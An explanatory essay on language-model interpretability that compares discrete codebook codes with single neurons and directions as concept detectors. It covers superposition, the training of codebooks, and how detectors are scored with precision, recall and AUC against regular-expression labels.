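# Discrete Codes and Single Neurons as Detectors of Linguistic Concepts in Language Models

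## What are neurons, directions and discrete codes?

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. In doing so, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, and interpretability research tries to work out what they represent. Researchers first have to choose a unit to interpret. They can study single activations, which are called neurons at one particular place in the network, or weighted combinations of many activations, which are called directions. They can also alter the network so that its activity comes from a fixed list of learned vectors, each either selected or not. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) calls these vectors codes and reports that they pick out simple textual concepts far more precisely than neurons do. How strongly this result counts against neurons depends a good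 deal on what "neuron", "direction" and "code" mean.

### From text to vectors

A transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each. That vector begins a running sum at the token's position, the residual stream. Every layer of the network then adds two more vectors to the sum. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*,

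$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

where $r^{(0)}$ is the token's initial vector, $a^{(i)}$ is the output of layer $i$'s attention block and $m^{(i)}$ is the output of its MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron). The attention block moves information between positions, so that the vector at "security" can come to reflect that the word before it was "social". The MLP block processes each position by itself. After the last layer, the network converts the sum at each position into scores for the next token.

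Inside the MLP block there are two matrix multiplications with a nonlinear step between them. The block takes a rescaled copy of the residual stream, $\gamma(r)$, and computes

$$n = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,\gamma(r) + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad m = W_{\text{out}}\,n + b_{\text{out}}$$

The function $\sigma$ acts on each number separately, leaving positive numbers roughly unchanged and mapping negative ones to about zero. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) uses "neuron" in the strict sense of one coordinate of $n$, taken immediately after the nonlinearity. A direction is a weighted sum of the coordinates of $n$ or of some other vector, and a neuron is the special case where all the weight is on one coordinate of $n$.

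### Eight concepts in eight neurons, then in three

Suppose a network has to mark which of eight months, January to August, a token names. It could devote one neuron to each month. Hinton (1986), writing with McClelland and Rumelhart, called this a local representation, and remarked that people find it so natural that many simply assume it is the best way to use parallel hardware. Eight neurons are more than the task needs, though. Three neurons that can each be on or off have eight joint states, one per month:

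| Month | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| February | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| March | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| April | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| May | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| June | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| July | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| August | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In this distributed representation, the pattern across neurons encodes the month, and no single neuron stands for any one month. Neuron A is on from May to August. As a detector of August, it is on for every August, but if the months are equally common, only a quarter of its firings are correct, and B and C do no better. The neurons together still contain all the information. The sum A + B + C reaches 3 only for August, and A − B + C reaches 2 only for June. Someone who inspected the neurons one by one would conclude that the network does not represent August, even though the direction A + B + C detects it exactly.

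Eight dedicated neurons can mark any of the 256 possible sets of the eight months, but three neurons cannot mark two months together. For example, superimposing the patterns for March and June gives the pattern for August. The three-neuron code also cannot distinguish January from no month at all. It works only because a single token rarely names two months.

Sparse coding lies between the two, with only a few units active at a time. For example, each month could be represented by two active neurons out of five. This gives ten possible pairs, enough for eight months, and each neuron responds to about three months instead of four. A local code is the limiting case, with only one active unit. Gurnee and colleagues point out that neuroscientists use the same scale for brains, from cells that respond to pictures of one particular actress, through small groups of cells, to "population" codes that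 depend on the response of a whole region.

The terms for these codes are older than language models and have never been used consistently. In 1989, Simon Thorpe illustrated a range of codes with shapes of different colours. Olah's *Distributed Representations* (2023) uses his examples to argue that the word "distributed" covers two separate ideas, composition and superposition. In composition, if one neuron means green and another means square, a green square activates both, and each neuron keeps one plain meaning. Superposition can pack sixteen coloured shapes into four on-off neurons, but the individual neurons lose their plain meanings. So a distributed representation does not necessarily have unreadable neurons. The two strategies compete for capacity, because *m* on-off neurons can hold about *m* features that combine freely or exponentially many that never occur together, but not both.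 *Local versus distributed*, a 2005 commentary, called the opposition between local and distributed codes a poor taxonomy.

Connectionists in the 1980s, who modelled thought with networks of simple units, already suspected that single units might mean little. Arora and his co-authors credit Paul Smolensky with observing that a network's high-level concepts need not line up with its neurons. His chapter on the neural and conceptual interpretation of such models appeared in Rumelhart's collection *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986). In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) trained networks that took their own previous activity as input. Tamkin and colleagues quote his conclusion that a "given node participates in representing multiple concepts." He added that a node on its own might not correspond to any feature. His next paper on the subject, *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent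 Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, described the underlying problem as one of capacity, because language is open-ended and the network has fixed resources.

### Why some neurons have several meanings

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, turned the capacity problem into an experiment small enough to follow by hand. They generated lists of artificial features, $x$, in which each feature was zero with some fixed probability. A network had to squeeze the list into a shorter vector, $h = Wx$, and then rebuild it as

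$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. Errors on important features cost more than errors on unimportant ones. When features were usually present, a network with five features and two dimensions kept the two most important and discarded the rest. When features were rare, it began to store extra ones along directions that were no longer at right angles. A version without the ReLU never did this, and always kept only as many features as it had dimensions.

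A small example shows why rarity and the ReLU matter. Five features can be represented in a plane by directions of length one that point to the corners of a regular pentagon. When only the first feature is active, the readings along the five directions are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The two readings of 0.31 are interference from the first feature in its neighbours' directions. A bias of −0.31 followed by a ReLU sets every reading to zero except the first, which becomes 0.69. When the first and third features are active together, their own readings fall to 0.19, which the bias and ReLU reduce to zero. The reading for the second feature, which lies between them, rises to 0.62 and stays positive after the bias, so the output shows only a feature that is inactive. If features are active together rarely enough, representing five with occasional errors is more useful than representing two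 perfectly.

In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. If the dimensions are neurons, features share neurons, and some neurons must be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. This is because a layer can represent a feature only if at least one of its neurons responds to it. If there are more features than neurons, some neuron must respond to two or more.

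The counting argument shows only that *some* neurons are polysemantic. Others may still be monosemantic, with one feature each. In the toy networks, the least important features lost their clean dimensions first and the most important ones lost theirs last, so a common concept might have its own neuron even in a layer where most neurons are polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons also don't prove that there are more features than neurons. For example, one feature might set two neurons to (1, 1) and another might set them to (1, −1). Both neurons then respond to both features, although there are as many neurons as features and the two directions do not interfere. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites a glossary by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda on this point, that the features may have a good set of axes other than the standard one. Polysemantic neurons are therefore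 evidence that the features don't line up with individual neurons, and only weaker evidence that there are more features than neurons.

Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what to generalize from toy networks to real ones. Later researchers have reported superposition in the early layers of real language models.

### Why it matters where the coordinates come from

If features are directions, there has to be some reason to expect any of them to coincide with single coordinates. In the residual stream there is almost none. Rotate every vector in the stream, apply the reverse rotation to the weights that take their input from it, and to a good approximation the model computes exactly what it did before, although every coordinate now holds a different number. Nothing in the architecture distinguishes the old axes from the new ones. (Gurnee and colleagues allow for quirks of the optimization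 procedure, which could favour some axes anyway.)

An elementwise nonlinearity removes this freedom. Applying a ReLU to the vector (1, −1) gives (1, 0). If we first rotate the vector by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The results differ because the ReLU acts along particular axes. Elhage and colleagues call a set of axes singled out by the architecture a privileged basis, and use the word "neuron" only for coordinates in such a basis. In a privileged basis, it makes sense to ask whether a coordinate has a meaning of its own, though it may not have one.

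There is some evidence that the distinction matters in practice. Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of components that would preserve subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, when they fixed everything else at its average value. Sets of neurons were about a hundred times smaller than sets of coordinates from the MLP block's output, one matrix multiplication later. Arora and colleagues hypothesize that the privileged basis explains the gap. This seems reasonable, though the experiment measures what a computation depends on, not how well any coordinate detects a concept.

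The word "neuron" needs the same care. Tamkin and colleagues count 128 neurons in each MLP layer of a small transformer whose token vectors also have 128 coordinates. MLP blocks in that model family usually have more hidden units than outputs, so the 128 "neurons" are probably output coordinates. These are not neurons in the strict sense, and there is less reason to expect each one to have its own meaning, so codes would outperform them more easily than they would outperform neurons.

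### What is discrete about a discrete code

A codebook is a long list of vectors, called codes, inserted at one place in the network. It measures the angle between each incoming activation vector and every code, selects the *k* codes closest to the activation in direction, and replaces the activation with their sum. This replacement discards whatever the selected codes do not capture, so the network needs retraining to work with the codebook.

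A code is both discrete and distributed, although people sometimes contrast the two terms. It is discrete because it is either selected or not, and distributed because its vector generally has nonzero entries in many coordinates, like the pattern (1, 1, 1) for August in the three-neuron network. Suppose we gave that network a codebook with eight entries, one for each month it represents, and always selected exactly one. The month would then have a local representation over the list of codes, but its representation over the three neurons would still be distributed. A neuron, by contrast, occupies a single coordinate and has a graded value.

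Comparing codes with neurons therefore changes several things at once. One is that a code points in an oblique direction, while a neuron lies along an axis. Where features are in superposition, or merely rotated as in the two-neuron example, an oblique vector can match a concept that no axis matches. Any method that finds oblique directions would have this advantage, whether or not it is discrete.

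The lists also differ in length. Tamkin and colleagues gave each codebook 10,000 codes by default. Their larger language model had one codebook for each of 16 attention heads in each of 24 layers, for a total of 3.84 million codes, while its residual stream was 1,024 numbers wide. Many codes in a trained codebook may never fire. The best match from a long list tends to look better than the best match from a short one, even when the typical entry is no better.

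Discrete codes also differ from neurons and directions in being either on or off, which gives them their name. Tamkin and colleagues argue that graded values are hard to interpret. For example, if a feature has a strength of 0.52, it is unclear whether the concept is present, or whether a larger number would mean more of the concept or more certainty about it. One direction can also carry several features, since later weights can separate its low, middle and high values. They also worry that a network might carry information in small activations that an observer would dismiss as noise. This is impossible with codes, because an unselected code contributes exactly zero. They concede that many real properties, such as sentiment, come in degrees, that a network might spread one feature over a combination of codes, and that codes may still be polysemantic, with one code holding several features.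 Whether a code is selected also depends on the other codes, since it can drop out because *k* others fit better, whereas a neuron's value does not depend on how active its neighbours are.

Finally, retraining changes the model's weights along with adding the codebook, so Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that they are interpreting a new network rather than the original. Good codes could mean that the original model already represented the concept in a way that single neurons don't reveal, or that retraining changed the model so that a code could capture it. A concept-detection score is not enough to distinguish these explanations. Sparse autoencoders offer a partial check. They are separate networks that learn many oblique directions from a model without changing it, and their features vary in strength instead of being on or off. If they detect a concept as well as codes do, and neurons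 detect it badly, neither on-off selection nor retraining is needed to explain the gap between codes and neurons.

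## How is a language model made to compute with discrete codes?

Tamkin and colleagues insert codebooks at many points in a trained language model, then continue training it until it predicts text well again. The details of this procedure affect what we can learn from a code, because they determine which parts of the network become discrete and how closely the result resembles the original model.

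### One pass through a codebook

Let $a$ be the activation vector at one token position and $c_1, \dots, c_C$ the codes. The codebook computes the cosine similarity between the activation and every code,

$$\text{sim}(a, c_i) = \frac{a \cdot c_i}{|a|\,|c_i|}$$

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. It then takes the set $S$ of the $k$ codes with the highest similarity and replaces the activation with their sum:

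$$a' = \sum_{i \in S} c_i$$

The similarities determine which codes are included in the sum, but not how much each one counts. A code that barely makes the top $k$ contributes its whole vector, just as a near-perfect match does.

Suppose a codebook has four codes of two numbers each, $k$ is 2, and the activation is (3, 2):

| Code | Vector | Similarity to (3, 2) | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c_1$ | (2, 0) | 0.83 | yes |
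| $c_2$ | (1, 1) | 0.98 | yes |
| $c_3$ | (0, 2) | 0.55 | no |
| $c_4$ | (−1, 1) | −0.20 | no |

The output is (2, 0) + (1, 1) = (3, 1). The activation (6, 4) points the same way as (3, 2), so it gives the same output, and the difference in length disappears. So does a good deal else. Every activation whose first number is positive and larger than its second gives (3, 1), including (3, −5), which hardly resembles it. With 10,000 codes the matches are much closer, but a codebook still maps a whole region of activations to a single output. (The example leaves out layer normalization, a rescaling of each activation before the comparison, which Tamkin and colleagues found made training more accurate and stable.)

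An attention block has several heads, each of which gathers its own kind of information from earlier positions. Each head has its own codebook, which acts on the head's output before a matrix maps that output into the residual stream. An MLP block has one codebook, placed after the block's second matrix multiplication, so its codes are vectors over the block's output coordinates rather than over its neurons in the strict sense.

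Tamkin and colleagues did not put a codebook on the residual stream, because deep networks are hard to train without an intact one. Their main language model is a 410-million-parameter network from the open Pythia family, which they fine-tuned on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The version whose codes they analyze has a codebook on each of its 384 attention heads but none on its MLP blocks, which still add continuous vectors to the stream.

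### How the codes and the network learn together

Training minimizes a sum of two losses, $\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}}$, with $\lambda$ set to 1. One is the usual loss for a language model, which is low when the model gives high probability to each actual next token $x_i$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} = -\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

The other keeps the codebook's output $\mathcal{C}(a)$ close to its input:

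$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}} = \text{MSE}\big(\mathcal{C}(a),\ \text{stop-gradient}(a)\big)$$

This reconstruction loss is needed because the codebook selects codes by cosine similarity, which ignores length. Without the loss, codes could keep growing without affecting which ones are selected, and in practice this made training unstable. The stop-gradient makes the training procedure treat the activation as a constant, so the loss changes only the codes, moving them toward the activation. Tamkin and colleagues found that the network's abilities suffered without this restriction.

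In the example, the output (3, 1) differs from the activation (3, 2) by 1 in the second number, so the mean squared error is 0.5. A small training step on this loss might change the selected codes to (2, 0.1) and (1, 1.1), which would bring their sum to (3, 1.2), and leave the codes $c_3$ and $c_4$ unchanged.

The language-model loss is harder to use. Changing the activation from (3, 2) to (3, 2.1) does not change the output at all, so the derivative of the output with respect to the activation is zero almost everywhere. Gradient descent therefore gets no information about how to adjust the weights that produced the activation. The usual remedy is the straight-through estimator, which substitutes a false but useful derivative. Lu, Koyun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Stationarity*, a study of image models, write it for a single selected code $c$ as

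$$Q(a) = a + \text{stop-gradient}(c - a)$$

When the network computes its output, the two copies of $a$ cancel and leave $c$. When it computes gradients, it treats the bracket as a constant, so the derivative with respect to $a$ is 1, as if the codebook had copied its input. If a larger second number in the codebook's output would lower the loss, training increases the second number of the activation. Enough such steps should move the activation across a boundary, to codes whose sum has a larger second number. Tamkin and colleagues also pass gradients to the selected codes only. With this rule they could train all 24 layers at once, in 20,000 steps for the WikiText model.

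### How much information gets through

The output of a codebook depends only on which $k$ of its $C$ codes it selects, and their order makes no difference. There are "$C$ choose $k$" possible selections, so one pass transmits at most

$$\left\lceil \log_2 \binom{C}{k} \right\rceil \text{ bits.}$$

The toy codebook has six possible pairs, or 3 bits. For one code out of 10,000, $\log_2 10{,}000$ is about 13.3, which rounds up to 14. For eight codes,

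$$\binom{10{,}000}{8} = \frac{10{,}000 \times 9{,}999 \times \cdots \times 9{,}993}{8!} \approx 2.47 \times 10^{27}$$

which is just under $2^{91}$, so the limit is 91 bits. For 100 codes it is 804. Tamkin and colleagues compare these figures with a vector of 1,024 numbers, which takes 16,384 bits at 16 bits per number and 4,096 bits at 4 bits per number.

The comparison makes the attention codebooks look more restrictive than they are. The 91-bit limit applies to one codebook, which replaces 64 numbers rather than 1,024. A layer with 16 heads has 16 codebooks, so its limit is 1,456 bits against 16,384, a reduction by a factor of about 11, not the 180 that one codebook suggests. This limit is still well below the capacity of the 4-bit vector. But Tamkin and colleagues also trained a version with 64 codes per head, and the same formula gives it about 8,900 bits per layer, more than twice that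 capacity.

These are upper limits, and a trained codebook may transmit much less. In the toy example, $c_1$ and $c_3$ can never be selected together, because for any activation, $c_2$ or $c_4$ fits better than at least one of them.

### What the codes cost

Tamkin and colleagues report the following results on WikiText-103. The loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct next token, so lower is better.

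| Model | Loss | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 410M, fine-tuned, no codebooks | 2.41 | 50.52% |
| 160M, fine-tuned, no codebooks | 2.72 | 46.75% |
| 410M, attention codebooks, $k$ = 8 | 2.74 | 46.68% |
| 410M, attention codebooks, $k$ = 64 | 2.55 | 48.44% |
| 410M, MLP codebooks, $k$ = 100 | 3.03 | 42.47% |
| 410M, grouped MLP codebooks, 16 × ($k$ = 64) | 2.57 | 48.46% |

In the published abstract, Tamkin and colleagues call the degradation from adding codebooks "modest". The accuracy of the model they analyze falls by less than four percentage points. Its loss rises from 2.41 to 2.74, which means that it gives the correct token about 28% less probability on (geometric) average. That loss is about the same as that of a model with well under half as many parameters.

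MLP codebooks did worse than attention codebooks, perhaps because one selection of 100 codes can carry at most 804 bits for the whole layer, while the 16 attention codebooks together can carry 1,456. Performance recovered when Tamkin and colleagues split the MLP output into 16 equal pieces and gave each its own smaller codebook. In a one-layer model trained on TinyStories, a set of synthetic children's stories, ungrouped MLP codebooks did not reduce accuracy, which was 59.47%, compared with 59.27% for the fine-tuned original.

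Performance drops more on their synthetic task, where the text is a random walk through 100 numbered states and each state allows only ten successors. The original network made a valid transition 96.77% of the time, and the network with one code per attention head did so 96.39% of the time. With one code per head and one per MLP block, validity fell to 63.65%. Using 128 codes at each place raised it to 95.82%. Tamkin and colleagues chose the 63.65% network for their analysis of state codes. Its activity is the simplest to read because there is a single code at each place, but more than a third of its transitions are invalid.

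Codebooks also slow the model down, because it has to compare every activation with thousands of codes. On one A100 graphics processor, the 410M model's speed fell from 14.8 tokens per second to 4.6. Using FAISS, a library for fast similarity search, raised it to 7.2. A 70M model fell from 57.5 tokens per second to 27.9, or to 37.4 with FAISS. The 384 attention codebooks also add about 246 million numbers to the larger model's original 410 million parameters.

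Many of these codes may do nothing. In the analyzed network from the synthetic task, about 13,900 of the 200,000 codes, or 7%, fired at least once in 10,240 test sequences. The first MLP codebook used only 11 of its 10,000 codes, which makes sense because its codes mark which of the ten digits the current token is. It therefore transmits at most 4 bits rather than 14. No codebook used more than 3,071 codes. Yet Tamkin and colleagues found that training with fewer codes gave worse accuracy, so the extra codes seem to help during training.

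Lu and colleagues argue that codes die because training updates only the codes it selects while also changing the layers that produce the activations. A code that goes unselected for a while stays where it was as the activations drift away from it, which makes it even less likely to be selected later. In their experiments on images of faces, two new update rules that also move the unselected codes kept nearly the whole codebook in use. Codes may die the same way in codebook features, where unselected codes also receive no gradient. This is probably not the only cause, though, since a layer that only has to tell ten digits apart does not need 10,000 codes.

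### What happens when the original model stays fixed

If the codes already matched the structure of the original model, it should be possible to learn them without changing that model. Tamkin and colleagues tried this in their ablations, which are reruns with one part of the method changed. The table gives next-token accuracy for the two language models and the share of valid transitions for the synthetic task, all with attention codebooks:

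| Training | TinyStories | Synthetic task | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 57.91% | 96.39% | 46.16% |
| Full method from random starting weights | 55.67% | 52.35% | 38.53% |
| Model frozen, codebooks trained on both losses or the language-model loss | 47.08% | 58.48% | 31.22% |
| Model frozen, codebooks trained on reconstruction only | 51.73% | 43.44% | 28.35% |

To perform well, the network has to adapt to its codes. The full method reaches 46.68% accuracy on WikiText in the main results, but freezing the model lowers WikiText accuracy by 15 to 18 points. A frozen layer can't adjust to activations that differ from those it was trained on, and any error in one codebook's output changes the input of every later layer. When all the weights are trained, earlier layers can learn to produce activations close to sums of codes, and later layers can learn to use those sums.

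The original model may still have had discrete structure. The test was severe, because the codebooks for the frozen model had to replace activations at 384 places at once, with eight unscaled vectors at each place. Tamkin and colleagues also say they did not tune every ablation exhaustively, and one result suggests that this mattered. On TinyStories, codebooks trained only to reconstruct the frozen model's activations predicted the next token better than codebooks trained on the original loss, even though that loss directly rewards next-token prediction.

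Later methods learn discrete codes from a fixed model and ask less of them. Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, work only with states from the last layer. A small encoder maps each token's state $h$ to a vector $z$, a quantizer replaces $z$ with the nearest code $e$ out of 400, and a decoder tries to rebuild the state from that code alone. If $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt state, the loss is

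$$\mathcal{L} = |h - \hat{h}|^2 + 0.25\,|z - \text{stop-gradient}(e)|^2$$

Here the stop-gradient is on the code, so the second term pulls the encoder's output toward the code, the reverse of what happens in codebook features. This cannot damage the language model, because the encoder is not part of it. Each code moves toward a running average of the outputs assigned to it. A code that goes unused for 100 steps can be restarted at an output that the existing codes fit badly. After training, Yu and colleagues average the encoded states assigned to each code and treat the average as a concept. In a Qwen model that classified news stories, one concept covered the names of baseball players and another covered the names of football clubs.

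To check whether a concept matters to the model, Yu and colleagues remove its direction from the state that determines the classification and measure how much the model's confidence changes. They tested RoBERTa, Llama and Qwen models on three classification tasks. In six of nine cases, removing a concept found with the codes had a larger effect than removing concepts found by either of two clustering methods. The margins over plain K-means clustering were often small, and the clearest advantage was in memory use, which was 2.5 gigabytes for 500,000 tokens, against 17.5. The codes also had larger effects than concepts built from each token's strongest sparse-autoencoder feature. But when Yu and colleagues switched off five such features directly on a toxicity task, confidence changed by 0.327, slightly more than the 0.304 they got with a code.

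Because the language model stays frozen, these codes describe the original model, unlike those of Tamkin and colleagues. They show how its final states group together. The model never computes with the codes, each token gets only one, and Yu and colleagues tested them only on classification. The groups can still be informative. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025), which also learns a codebook from a model's states, reports that the word "entertainment" gets one code in a negative film review and a different one in a positive review. Those codes evidently reflect a word's context as well as the word itself.

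Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, come closer to codebook features. They train sparse autoencoders and transcoders (networks that imitate what an MLP block computes from its input) on a fixed model, keep the $k$ most active features, and set each of those to exactly 1:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{Binarise}[\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})] + b_{\text{dec}}$$

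Unlike a codebook, this method uses one set of vectors to detect features and another to write them out, and it selects features by dot product rather than by angle. When Quirke and colleagues put the result back into the original model, the model's next-token loss rose more than it did with graded features. This test measures how much an on-or-off description of the original computation leaves out. Retraining the model or grouping its final states can't measure that.

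Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, also turn a fixed model's states into zeros and ones. They penalize features that fire often across a batch of examples or that vary together, instead of limiting how many features can be on. They too found that rounding loses information, and they offer a variant that combines several bits into one graded value.

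A model can also be designed to use discrete codes from the start. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026) describes a model that averages the states of neighbouring tokens and predicts the next average using codebooks. The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar model. Both are meant to improve prediction, though. In ArchPreview, the prediction is a weighted combination of codebook entries, so entries contribute to varying degrees instead of being either selected or not.

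### Are features points or directions?

On-or-off selection loses information, but Tamkin and colleagues argue for it by contrasting two views of how networks represent features. They propose that a feature is a point, meaning a fixed vector that the network either adds or leaves out. Most sparse autoencoders are built on the view that a feature is a direction, and that an activation's extent along it gives the feature's strength or the probability that the feature is present.

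A numerical example shows how one direction can carry several features. Suppose $x$ is the value along some direction and the next layer compares $x$, $2x - 1$ and $5x - 7$. The largest of the three is $x$ when $x$ is below 1, $2x - 1$ when $x$ is between 1 and 2, and $5x - 7$ when $x$ is above 2. Someone who looks only at the highest values of $x$ will find only one of the three features. A code has a single strength, so it can't carry different features at different strengths.

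This, or something close to it, happens in practice. Quirke and colleagues show a graded transcoder feature that fires inside Python docstrings when its activation is in the top 70% of its range, and in various unrelated contexts when its activation is lower. A description based on its strongest activations would be wrong about many of its firings.

The related worry about information hidden in weak activations applies less widely. Tamkin and colleagues had in mind autoencoders whose training discourages small values without eliminating them. An autoencoder that keeps only its top $k$ features sets the others to exactly zero, as a codebook does, but the selected features keep their graded strengths, so exact zeros don't require on-or-off codes. In the WikiText model, graded information can still bypass the codebooks through the MLP blocks.

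Tamkin and colleagues concede that features might be spread over combinations of codes, so that codes 1 and 2 together mean happiness and codes 1 and 3 together mean cars. They reply that cosine similarity is too simple a rule to select codes in very complicated ways, and that combinations of directions pose the same problem. I don't think the rule offers much protection, since it governs only the final step. Training also adjusts the layers before the codebook, and these can perform complicated computations that bring an activation close to whichever combination of codes is useful.

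In the synthetic task, some codes fire for several states with similar successors. For codes that hold several features, the researchers suggest using larger codebooks or varying $k$ with the input, but they don't claim that either would solve the problem. In a Stanford AI Lab post about the work, they add that many codes in the larger language model look uninterpretable at a glance.

Tamkin and colleagues note that a network could represent properties that come in degrees, such as sentiment, by using different codes for different degrees or by activating several codes at the same or nearby positions. They also take the codebook models' good predictions as a sign that the networks can handle such properties. Either method would preserve degree but lose simplicity, because a reader would have to find all the related codes and work out how they combine. The good predictions are also weaker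 evidence for WikiText than for TinyStories, because the WikiText model's loss rose and its MLP blocks stayed continuous.

Quirke and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether features are easier to understand when they are on-or-off instead of graded. They had a language model describe each feature from examples, then had a language model use the description to judge whether the feature fired on a highlighted token. In SmolLM2-135M, a small open model, on-or-off features matched or beat graded ones when every feature counted equally, but graded features were often better when features were weighted by how often they fired. Some features in the on-or-off transcoders fired very often but had no discernible meaning, including one that fired on more than half of all tokens. No graded feature in that layer fired on more than a tenth of tokens.

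Quirke and colleagues suspect that these constantly active features took on information that weak activations would otherwise have carried, and that some polysemanticity may be impossible to remove. Cho and colleagues penalize frequent firing directly and report no such features. The problem may therefore come partly from the training objective rather than from on-or-off values themselves, but the two methods differ in too many other ways to tell.

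## How can a simple text pattern test a concept detector?

To compare how well a code and a neuron detect years, a researcher first needs to know where the years are. Labelling every token of a large text by hand would take too long, but a short rule can recognize some concepts by their spelling. A regular expression is such a rule, written in a notation that most text-search tools accept. In `2\d\d\d`, each `\d` stands for any digit, so the expression matches a 2 followed by three digits, such as 2011 or 2014, but not 1914. Tamkin and colleagues give this expression as the test for a code that seems to fire on years beginning with 2.

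A program runs the expression over the text and gives each token a pattern label, which is "yes" if the token belongs to a match and "no" otherwise. These labels are the ground truth for scoring every detector. They are easy to produce and consistent, and anyone can inspect the rule behind them. But they can be wrong, because the expression above matches the 2500 in "2500 metres" and even the last four digits of 12345.

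### Scoring a code and a neuron

A code gives a yes-or-no answer at each token. Comparing these answers with the labels produces four counts. True positives (TP) are tokens where the code fires and the pattern matches. False positives (FP) are firings without a match, false negatives (FN) are matches without a firing, and true negatives (TN) are all the remaining tokens. Gurnee and colleagues use the standard formulas:

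$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of the detector's firings that are correct, and recall is the share of true occurrences that it catches. F1 combines the two and is low if either one is low. None of the three depends on true negatives. This is useful because very few tokens are years, so a detector that never fired would still be right about almost every token.

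In a text where the pattern matches 200 tokens, a code might fire on 160 tokens, 144 of which the pattern also matches. The code's precision is then 144/160, or 90%, its recall is 144/200, or 72%, and its F1 is 0.80.

A neuron has a numerical value at every token, so using it as a yes-or-no detector requires a threshold. Tamkin and colleagues choose the threshold that gives the neuron the same recall as the code. In the example, we rank the 200 true tokens by the neuron's value from highest to lowest, set the threshold at the value of the 144th, and count how many tokens in the whole text reach it. If 360 do, the neuron's precision at matched recall is 144/360, or 40%. Tamkin and colleagues repeat this for every neuron in the network and compare the code with the most precise one.

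Other thresholds give the same neuron different scores:

| Threshold | Firings | Correct firings | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 50 | 40 | 80% | 20% | 0.32 |
| 2.0 | 160 | 100 | 62.5% | 50% | 0.56 |
| 1.2 | 360 | 144 | 40% | 72% | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 190 | 19% | 95% | 0.32 |

The neuron's precision and recall vary with the threshold, while the code has only one value for each, so the two should be compared at the same recall. Someone who looked only at the neuron's 80% precision at the highest threshold could conclude that it is nearly as good as the code, even though it misses four-fifths of the years at that threshold.

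One could also draw a curve for the code by varying a threshold on its cosine similarity to the activation. But later layers receive either the code's vector or nothing, so every point except the code's actual operating point would describe a detector that the network does not use. The neuron's threshold is artificial too, because later layers receive its graded value.

Matched recall therefore compares the two detectors at the code's recall. In the table, the neuron's F1 is highest at 50% recall, and the code's recall is higher than that. If each detector is scored at its best F1, the code still leads by 0.80 to 0.56, but the gap looks smaller than 90% against 40% precision. Reporting the neuron's whole curve alongside the code's single point would show both facts.

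If a concept has few true occurrences, one of the many neurons searched may fit them by luck. Gurnee and colleagues guard against this by selecting neurons on one set of examples and scoring them on another.

### Why a high AUC can hide a useless detector

To avoid choosing a threshold, researchers often report the AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A random detector has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. The AUC does not depend on how common the concept is. This makes it convenient for comparing concepts of different frequencies, but precision depends heavily on frequency. If $\pi$ is the share of tokens that are positive, $R$ is the recall and $F$ is the false-positive rate (the share of negative tokens on which the detector fires), then

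$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

If a concept occurs once per 100,000 tokens, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate produces more than a thousand false positives for every true positive. Ten million tokens contain 100 occurrences, and the detector catches 90 of them. It also fires on 99,999 of the 9,999,900 other tokens, so its precision is 90/100,089, or about 0.09%.

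Yet if this detector is either on or off, and ties count as half, its AUC is 0.945. Reducing its false-positive rate to about nine in a million, at the same recall, would make half of its firings correct. This would raise its precision more than 500-fold, but its AUC only to 0.950.

The effect is milder for years, which are more common. If one token in 500 were a year, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of 15%. For a particular compound word or a rare name, a high AUC is very little evidence that a given firing is correct.

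### Where pattern labels go wrong

Patterns are often incomplete. Tamkin and colleagues note that their expression for countries omits some countries and spellings. A detector that fires on an omitted country is counted as wrong, so they expect the measured precision to be too low for both codes and neurons. If 10 of the 16 apparent errors in the example were countries missing from the list, the code's true precision would be 154/160, or 96%. If the neuron fired on the same ten, its precision would rise from 40% to 43%. The code would still have higher precision than the neuron, though this is not guaranteed for every pattern.

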